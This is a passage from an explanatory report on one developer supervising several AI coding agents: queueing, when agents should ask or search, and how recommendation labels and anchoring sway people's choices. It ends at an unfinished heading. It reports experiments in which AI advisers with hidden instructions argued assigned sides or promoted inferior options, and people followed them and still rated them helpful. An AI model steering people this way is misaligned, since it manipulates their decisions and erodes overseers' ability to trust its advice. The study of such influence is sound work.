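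Agents usually need different amounts of attention. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect times to work out which mixed teams of robots one person could manage. A simple version of this method adds up the share of the developer's time that each agent takes. An agent that runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes 20%. One that writes tests alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 takes 10%, and one that stops after every 5 minutes of work for a 5-minute design discussion takes 50%. Together, the three agents take 80% of the developer's time.

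Longer runs don't always let one person supervise more agents. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot that can work alone for longer may also need more elaborate instructions. With coding agents, review is likely to take longer too. If an agent's run grows from 20 minutes to an hour and the time to check its work grows from 5 minutes to 15, the fan-out is still 5.

Shorter interactions raise fan-out quickly, which makes the formula easy to misuse. A developer who cuts each review from five minutes to one has a fan-out of 21, even if they have stopped reading the work. Olsen and Goodrich wanted to reduce interaction effort without making the work worse, but their formula doesn't measure quality.

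### Queues and switching

The basic estimate assumes that agents stop one at a time, in a regular rotation. In practice, two may stop in the same minute and then none for a quarter of an hour. Later versions of the formula added waiting time and the time it takes to switch between robots.

The table below shows how much these matter, based on a standard queueing model. Agents run for 20 minutes on average, and both runs and contacts vary randomly in length. The developer only attends to agents. In the last two columns, each contact takes ten minutes because the developer spends five of them remembering what that agent was doing.

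| Agents | Working at any moment (5-minute contacts) | Average wait | Working at any moment (10-minute contacts) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | None | 0.7 | None |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2 minutes | 1.6 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6 minutes | 1.9 | 22 minutes |
| 8 | 3.9 | 16 minutes | 2.0 | 50 minutes |

With five-minute contacts, the fifth agent is still worth having, though on average only 3.2 of the five are working instead of four. Adding three more agents raises that average by less than one. With ten-minute contacts, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 3, and going from five agents to eight lengthens the queue but barely increases the number working.

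Even these numbers are probably optimistic, because contact time is unlikely to stay fixed. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem, and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich add that a person's working memory is limited, and that robots sent into a crowded space get in each other's way. Coding agents that edit the same files have a similar problem.

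### When an agent should ask if others need the same person

Fan-out is calculated as if the need for contact were fixed, but an agent can often avoid a question by looking for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how several agents supervised by one person should choose between asking and looking.

In their model, each agent has its own task and lacks one fact that only part of the task depends on. Suppose one of the billing developer's agents is building the subscription page but hasn't been told whether prices should include tax. It can lay out the page in the meantime, and it may find the answer in old invoices.

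Time is divided into short periods. In each one, an agent can search the records, do one unit of its other work, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching until the reply comes. If a search succeeds before then, the agent withdraws the question. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question.

A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimize the expected total of four penalties: one for each period a task remains unfinished (higher for urgent tasks), one for each search, one for notifying the person, and one for the person's time in answering.

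Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. If the agent has already sent its question and has no other work left, it should search again while the person is away as long as q(k) times the cost a successful search could avoid (the person's answer plus the expected wait) exceeds the cost of a search. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, this rule justifies up to five searches. The agent should ask at once and search while it waits if the cost of notifying the person is low, but search several times before asking if that cost is high.

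**Why other work can favour asking earlier.** One might expect an agent with plenty to do to put off its question. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be right. Take a case where a delay of one period, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a single search settles whether they do. The expected total costs are:

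| The agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work would be idle while it waited for a reply, so it may as well search. An agent with a page still to lay out can do that while the person answers, but searching would delay the page. With these figures, the best first move differs between the two agents only if the chance that the records hold the answer is between 42% and 52.5%, and the saving is small. But agents with more work tend to rely more on the person across a much wider range of conditions. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

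The option to withdraw a question works in a similar way. In the same example, an agent that couldn't search after asking should search first, at a cost of 3.60. An agent that can withdraw its question should ask at once, which lowers the cost to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A team therefore shouldn't judge its agents only by how few questions they ask.

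### Why ranking the questions separately fails

An obvious way to manage a queue is to give each question a score for urgency and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on an agent's own task can always give the best order. Their example has three tasks, none with other work left:

- **Task A** is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer.
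- **Task B** has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- **Task C** has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can answer its question.

The person is always available, and searches, notifications and answers cost very little. The expected total cost depends on whose question the person answers first:

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 | Not present |
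| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent one, while B's agent searches for its own answer. When task C joins the queue, the person should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, so the person can go straight from B to C. If the person answered A first, B's search would probably fail, leaving both B and C waiting. No fixed score for each task can rank A above B in the first case and below B in the second.

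### The pairwise policy

A computer can find the best plan for a few tasks by working through every possibility, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, works as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each task as if it had a person to itself.
2. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks that share one person.
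3. Subtract the two single-task costs from the cost of the pair. The difference is the price of sharing, or how much the two tasks delay each other.
4. Estimate the future cost of the whole group by adding all the single-task costs and all the prices of sharing.
5. In each period, choose the combination of searches, work, questions and answers with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Then see what happens and repeat.

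Suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value for one agent and 1 for the other. If the person answers the more urgent agent first, the other waits two extra periods on average, so the expected loss from sharing the person's attention is 2 units.

The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack a fact. When every remaining answer has to come from the person rather than from searching, the policy is within a factor of two of optimal.

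Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. They also compared it with simpler rules:

| Simpler rule | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask about the most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Work until stuck, search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 30.6% |
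| Make the best choice for each agent as if it had the person to itself | 1.1% |

The first three rules are crude because none of them weighs the resources a search uses against its chance of success. Only the last comparison isolates the value of coordination, which is small with three or four agents. Most of the 18% to 31% therefore comes from deciding sensibly, for each agent, whether to search or ask. Coordination matters more in larger groups. In separate simulations, its saving over the last rule rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

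Coordination also saves more when the search cost is high. An agent that considers only its own task may decide a search isn't worthwhile, even though a successful search would also free the person for the other agents. In groups of four tasks with no other work and the highest search cost, the pairwise policy saved 3.9% compared with the last rule.

In a further test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted person answering questions. When searches were expensive, coordination made no difference if the person was always available, because the agents asked everything, but the pairwise policy saved 11.2% over the rule that treats each agent separately if the person was available a quarter of the time. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from only ten groups and the savings varied widely between them (a standard deviation of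 27.2 points). The model's own prediction of 9.4% is better evidence.

The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. Wrong estimates usually had little effect, but in the worst case the policy performed 10.3% worse than the optimum. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, treating each agent separately worked better.

A more important limitation is that the person's answers in the model are always correct, as are the results of successful searches. The tenth answer in a row takes the same effort as the first and is just as reliable. A developer with four agents waiting may well answer in a hurry, and approvals in Anthropic's experiment were less reliable late in a session. If errors rise with the number of questions, agents should search more and ask less than the model implies they should. The agents in the model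 also never act on a guess and correct it later, which often takes the least effort in coding. Real people also tend to check in and answer several questions together, while the model allows one answer per period. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these last two limits and suggest them for future work.

Some of their advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An agent should be able to keep working after asking a question and to withdraw it if the agent resolves it alone, and one system should manage the questions from all the agents that one person supervises.

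### How many people run agents in parallel

Outside the AI companies, most people still run one agent at a time. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex turns overlapped for each user during a week in June 2026. About 64% of people with personal accounts and 67% of those with business accounts never had two running at once, and most of the others never went above two. At OpenAI itself, 10.7% of users never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point.

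These figures are peaks, and an overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count, so someone who had five agents running at once for a minute is in the same group as someone who has five running all day. Total running time gives a better idea of the heaviest use. At the 99th percentile, an OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock.

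Anthropic's staff also use agents far more than most people do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, so they have to choose what to read.

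Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which includes monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions. These are shares of sessions, not of working time. Some meta-work may reduce later interruptions, such as building a tool that sorts agents' requests.

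Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. In the queueing model above, with five-minute contacts, reaching 80% would take about 20 agents per developer. A simpler explanation is that people leave sessions open while they go to meetings or do other work. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents are not necessarily a problem. A developer who starts more agents to fill the gaps may finish more work, or may only add to the work waiting for review.

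### The "brain fry" survey

In the queueing model, a developer who is busy all day counts as fully productive, but constant supervision may be exhausting. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The researchers call this "brain fry". People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Participants described mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

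The survey is reasonable evidence that a sizable minority of AI users recognise the feeling. It can't show how often they have it, because someone who felt this way once last year would also answer yes. The question also names AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether their tiredness came from the tools, the deadline or the job. Julie Bedard, a BCG partner who worked on the study, told Axios that they had noticed the problem in people seen as very high performers. Such people may run more agents but also take on more work, so the agents may not be what tires them.

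The researchers link the strain to more errors, but workers' own reports of mistakes are a poor substitute for measuring the share of errors they catch. BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in a problem that better management could solve. The answers may still be accurate, but the same result from an independent group would be more convincing.

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* attributes the strain to the intense oversight that AI tools can require, and finds that AI can protect people from emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks. How much people use AI may therefore matter less than what work it leaves them to do. Some heavy users of coding agents give similar accounts. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), Quentin Rousseau, technology chief of the software company Rootly, says he gets more done with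 agents, but the stress of managing them is very different from the satisfaction of a hard day's work.

A developer can look for this effect in their own logs by comparing days with two agents to days with five. If corrections and later-discovered errors per finished task are higher on the five-agent days, five agents are too many, even if the queue is short.

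## Offering options without deciding for the person

A developer with several agents waiting wants to answer each question quickly, and a short list of ready-made answers makes that easy. But if the developer accepts the agent's recommended option without thinking, the question has taken up their time without changing what the agent does.

### How agents present a choice

Claude could always ask questions in plain text, but Anthropic found that people took longer than necessary to answer them. Its engineers tried having Claude write each question as a list with the alternatives in brackets. Claude sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format, so the engineers built a tool that shows the options in a dialog. The user can pick one or type a custom response. A shortcut listed in Anthropic's *Interactive mode* opens that response in a text editor, which helps when the answer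 needs a paragraph.

In Codex's open-source code, OpenAI instructs the model to offer two or three options, put the one it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to its label.

In the billing job, such a dialog might ask what should happen when a card payment fails. "Retry three times over a week (Recommended)" is at the top, followed by ending the subscription at once and by keeping it active while the shop emails the customer. The developer presses Enter. Apart from the merits of the option, four influences could explain that choice:

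| Influence | Why the person takes the option | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | They saw it before they had a view of their own | Asking for their view first |
| Order | It is at the top | Shuffling the list |
| Default | It is already selected, or happens if they do nothing | Selecting nothing in advance |
| Trust in the adviser | They think the agent probably knows best | Removing the label, or showing how often the agent is right |

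A team that wants to reduce the pull of a recommendation needs to know which of these matters most. Shuffling the list, for example, won't help if developers look for the label wherever it is.

### Anchoring, order and defaults

The classic anchoring experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Trust can't easily explain this difference, because a number from a wheel of fortune gives no information about the United Nations.

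Professional experience may not protect people much against anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it. But a real listing price carries some information, so this is a less pure case of anchoring than the wheel.

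The order of a list affects what even expert readers choose. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an essentially random order. The paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited, probably because busy readers skim a long list and stop early. A developer can take in three options at a glance, so order probably affects that choice less.

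*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Roughly, if half of people would otherwise choose an option, about three quarters would choose it when it was the default. Results varied a lot, and two studies found the reverse. Defaults had a larger effect when people took them as a sign of what the designer thought they should do, and a "recommended" label is that kind of sign.

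The true average is probably lower than 0.68, because journals tend to publish positive results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a broader collection of studies on nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented), and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. But that collection included many techniques weaker than defaults. A default is strongest when doing nothing selects it, as with automatic enrolment in a pension. In a question dialog, the person usually has to press a key, though a dialog with an idle timeout may submit whichever option is already selected.

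### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

Anchoring and automation bias are hard to tell apart, because both end with a person moving towards the machine's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured them separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

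The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted the cases in which an expert working alone had correctly placed a sample above or below the threshold, but then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong judgement. The AI therefore changed more of these judgements from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

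The 7% understates how often people follow bad advice. The 560 judgements include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so this kind of error couldn't occur. If the expert was right and the AI wrong in 150 cases (an invented number), the experts would have followed the bad advice in 25% of them.

The researchers measured anchoring by how far experts moved from their first estimate toward the AI's. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5 on the advice. In a statistical model of all the answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had 0.55. Under the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. Automation bias was no more frequent under the countdown, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

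A weight of 0.44 isn't excessive in itself. If two estimates have independent errors, the most accurate average gives the adviser a weight of

w = (own error variance) / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the AI and the expert are equally accurate, the AI's estimate should get a weight w of 0.5. If the AI's typical error is twice the expert's, w drops to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is often too little. More worryingly, the experts gave poor advice less weight but didn't manage to disregard it.

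The model may also overestimate the AI's influence. The AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both depend on the image, so they would tend to agree somewhat even if the expert never saw the AI's number. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from this agreement.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems across three experiments and 9,593 trials. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions determined whether the chatbot gave the right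 answer or a confident wrong one.

In the first experiment, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no chatbot, and access to a wrong one lowered it by 15. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it in 79.8% of those trials. The problems are designed to mislead, so some of these people would have made a mistake anyway, and the 15-point drop is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did.

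Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people with access to a chatbot became more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time. A developer's certainty after reading a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that they have checked it.

The second experiment added time pressure. A correct chatbot restored some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while a wrong one still lowered it. In the third, people earned money for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They overrode wrong answers much more often, but a wrong chatbot still reduced their accuracy. A developer rarely gets such quick feedback. It may take months to learn that three retries was a bad choice, and by then nobody may connect the problem with the question. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less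 or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability were more likely to follow wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But by the same figures, using the chatbot was reasonable. If it was right half the time, access raised accuracy by (25 − 15) / 2 = 5 percentage points on average. At these rates, access would leave average accuracy unchanged if the chatbot were right only 37.5% of the time. People could have done better still by checking its answers, since each problem contained all the information needed.

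### The study behind the 86% figure

Many of a developer's questions don't have answers that are so easy to check. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied decisions of that kind. They asked 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

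The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- **What to measure:** crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
- **How to compare farms:** by their results, with adjustments for other differences, or by how much those results changed over time.
- **Which farms to assess:** the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme.
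- **How to weight them:** by production or equally.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know the agent's side had been assigned. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched its side about half the time by chance, but they matched it 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when it argued for the other.

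Most participants hadn't taken a position before they heard the agent's view. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German summary of the paper, reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

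The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's side on that question shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). However, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this last analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, an agent can largely determine a conclusion through the smaller choices that lead to it.

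When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who didn't mention the agent may still have known it influenced them, since people asked to justify a statistical method normally give the reasons for it, not where they heard them. Whether or not they knew, a company can't tell from a written justification whether the person reached the decision independently.

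Unlike an ordinary agent, the one in this study had instructions to take a side. The study also used a single task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming, so they may have had weaker opinions than a developer has about their own shop. But agents also have preferences without instructions. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the experiment pushed different analysts in different directions, whereas in ordinary use the same model would push most of them the same way, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

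### When following the agent is rational

Suppose an agent makes the right technical choice 90% of the time and a developer working alone would do so 70% of the time. If the developer can't tell which recommendations are bad, they will be right most often by accepting all of them. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show anchoring or any other bias.

The 86% is stronger evidence of influence than ordinary agreement would be, because the coin flip shows that the agent's view caused the choices. It doesn't show that anyone chose badly, since both options were defensible. Someone with no strong view loses little by accepting a suggestion from an assistant that has done good work so far, as this one apparently had. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done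 with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

An experiment can show that people follow an adviser too readily only if some of the options are actually worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues ran one like this, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). They gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work, each with one good option and three inferior ones. AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it about five- to eightfold compared with a neutral adviser. In the financial decisions, the shift was as large as 38 percentage points.

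Most participants didn't notice that they were being misled. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A team that judges its agent's recommendations by user satisfaction would see only a small drop in satisfaction from advice like this. These advisers were trying to mislead, though, whereas a coding agent that recommends a poor option has usually just made a mistake.

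Expertise seems to help more when there is an error to find, such as an invalid calculation, than when the choice is between defensible options. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less of the test. In the farming study, by contrast, experience didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网.

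### An experiment on the label itself

None of these studies isolates the "recommended" label. In the farming study, participants heard the agent's arguments in conversation, so the arguments may have persuaded them. The pathologists saw a number, not a list. No published experiment seems to have varied only the label and the position of an option in an agent's question. It could work like this:

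1. The agent writes the options and records privately which one it prefers.
2. The program puts the label on that option, on another one or on none, at random.
3. It shuffles the order separately, and also chooses at random whether an option starts out selected.
4. It records the answer, how long the person took and whether they later changed their mind.

The label's effect is the difference between how often people choose the same option with and without it. Comparing the top position with the others shows the effect of order, and the preselected options show the effect of a default. To measure anchoring, the researchers could ask half of the participants for their own answer before showing the list. To test whether trust in the agent explains the label's effect, they could tell some participants that the labels are random. If the label still attracted those people, trust couldn't be the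 reason.

Putting the label on a bad option could damage a live project. A safer version would give each developer a written brief about an invented shop, with enough detail to make one answer correct. That would also show how often the label leads developers to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have chosen the correct one.

A test of this kind would need about 390 answers in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60%. The billing developer answers eight questions a day, so filling two groups would take about 98 working days, and longer in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A company with thousands of users could collect that many answers in an afternoon.

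### When a question with a recommendation isn't worth asking

The rule for when to ask changes if the agent's recommendation can sway the answer. Let p be the chance that the recommended option is right, with L and c the costs of a wrong guess and of a question, as before. If the developer follows a wrong recommendation with probability f, and otherwise answers correctly, the question is worth

(1 − p)L(1 − f) − c

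The question helps only when the recommendation is wrong and the developer doesn't follow it. Suppose the agent is 70% sure about the failed payments, a wrong guess costs 60 minutes and a question costs 5:

| Chance of following a wrong recommendation (f) | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 0.5 | 4 minutes |
| 0.72 | About 0 |
| 0.8 | −1.4 minutes |
| 1 | −5 minutes |

At f = 0.8, the agent would save the developer time by going ahead without asking. That value is close to Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, but it is probably too high here, because their participants were solving unfamiliar puzzles and some would have been wrong without the chatbot, while the billing developer knows the shop. Nobody has measured f for coding agents.

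When a developer is very likely to follow the label marking the agent's recommendation, it is usually better to remove the label but still ask the question, though this depends on who is more likely to be right. Suppose the label is right with probability p, and the developer follows it with probability f, whether it is right or wrong. Otherwise the developer decides alone and is wrong with probability e. The chance of a wrong answer is then e without the label and f(1 − p) + (1 − f)e with it. The label therefore reduces errors only if 1 − p is less than e, meaning that the agent is wrong less often than the developer would be.

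For the failed payments, if the agent is wrong 30% of the time and the developer 10%, then with f at 0.8 the label raises the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 26%. Counting the time spent on the question, asking with a label loses the most time, 20.6 minutes on average, compared with 18 for guessing and 11 for asking without a label.

The result reverses for a choice between two date-handling libraries if the agent is wrong 5% of the time and the developer 20%. The label then cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 8%. Labeling every question, or none, will therefore lead to more wrong answers than necessary in one of these two cases.

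### Other ways to present the options

Showing the options without a recommendation label suits questions about what the shop or its customers want, where the developer knows more than the agent. The program should shuffle the options and select none in advance, or the order may still reveal the agent's preference. But the developer loses useful advice on technical matters and may take longer to answer. The wording can still favour one option, and the list may leave out a good answer. A visible free-text field helps with missing answers, as long as typing isn't much slower than picking an option.

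Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest case for every option. In the farming study, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. For the failed payments, a useful reason would be "ending the subscription at once cuts off customers whose bank is briefly unavailable", because the developer can judge how much that matters. A reason like "cleaner and more robust" is less useful because the developer can't check it.

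Turner thinks developers can already get much of this by adding it to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. However, the same model writes the reasons for every option, and it may write weaker ones for options it doesn't recommend. Explaining only the recommended answer may not help much. The pathologists still moved towards the AI's estimates when they saw visual explanations with them.

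**The agent can give its recommendation after a first choice.** The developer picks an option, then sees which one the agent prefers and why. This lets them form their own view before the agent's answer can anchor it, and compare the two. The log can also record how often people change their answers and whether the changes turn out well. But this adds a step to every question, and people can still be swayed. In the farming study, 60% switched sides, though some of that switching may have been sensible.

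No experiment has compared these formats for coding agents. Until one does, a reasonable approach is to leave labels off questions about preferences, include them, with reasons, on technical questions, and save the two-step format for a few high-stakes decisions. Perhaps one or two of the billing day's eight questions would justify it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules on how their models should treat people's choices. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, before the revision of October 2026, OpenAI told its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user, much as in the value-of-information rule. It also told them not to steer users to serve the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. A model could object to a request it thought unwise, but the decision remained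 the user's.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid stopping, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way.

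The constitution also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking. One reason given is that a model that talks to so many people could influence a whole society by nudging each of them slightly. The agent in the farming study was honest, as its instructions required, but it wasn't balanced. An honest agent can still determine most of a person's decisions by giving its view first and arguing for one side.

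## Reviewing a plan or design that the model proposed

When an agent asks a question, the developer can see that there is a choice to make, but a plan contains many choices that the agent has already made. In two pages, the billing plan might settle how to store prices, when to retry a card, which payment company to use and what happens when someone cancels halfway through a month. The developer then approves or rejects all of it at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but we can't tell from that rate whether they reject the right ones.

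### Why a design is harder to judge than a command

A design rarely has a single right answer, whereas a permission prompt usually does. Anyone who understands a command to delete the live orders table can see at once that it's wrong. But two good developers might disagree about whether to keep subscriptions in the existing orders table, which means less code, or in a separate table, which makes reports easier to write. The reviewer has to judge how well the design suits this particular shop, including what it may need to do later.

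The reviewer also sees the design the agent chose but not the ones it passed over. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), three Claude models answered open-ended questions about which software tools to use, and each model named an average of one alternative or fewer per answer. To judge a recommendation like "use Stripe for payments", a developer has to know already that other payment companies exist and how they differ.

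Unlike a bad command, which often does damage within seconds, a bad design can work well for months. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, point out that architectural decisions become costly to revise as a system grows. They also suggest that designs are harder to specify and evaluate than code, which may be why researchers have studied them so little. A review they cite classified studies of language models in software engineering up to January 2024 and found that only 0.92% focused on design. In their survey of 65 practitioners, the most significant complaint about using language models for design was that the answers are too long, which is unlikely to make review easier.

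There is little direct evidence on how well developers review an agent's designs. The more informative experiments used flight simulators, tables of numbers, everyday errands and sketches, so applying their results to software takes some inference.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Much of the early work on automation bias came from aviation. In one experiment, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do (Aviation Today, 2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that the people without it did better.

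*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid. The aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. But people also missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they did so because they had the aid, not because of a general tendency to be complacent.

Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. As an invented example, suppose a developer working alone would notice 90% of the faults in a plan. With a list of risks written by the agent, the developer notices 93% of the faults on the list but only 50% of those the agent left out. If the agent leaves out more than about 7% of the faults, the developer would do better without the list.

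Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this in professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. In their scenarios, the pilots could make both omission errors (missing what the automation didn't flag) and commission errors (following it when it was wrong). Later experiments suggest that people can make commission errors by not finishing their check of the other information, by noticing that it contradicts the machine but discounting it, or by looking at it without taking it in. A developer reviewing the billing plan might never open the shop's terms of sale, or might read there that customers keep access until the end of the paid month and assume that the agent has allowed for it.

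The problem has since spread well beyond aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from Georgetown University's CSET, links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

### Checking figures that an AI extracted

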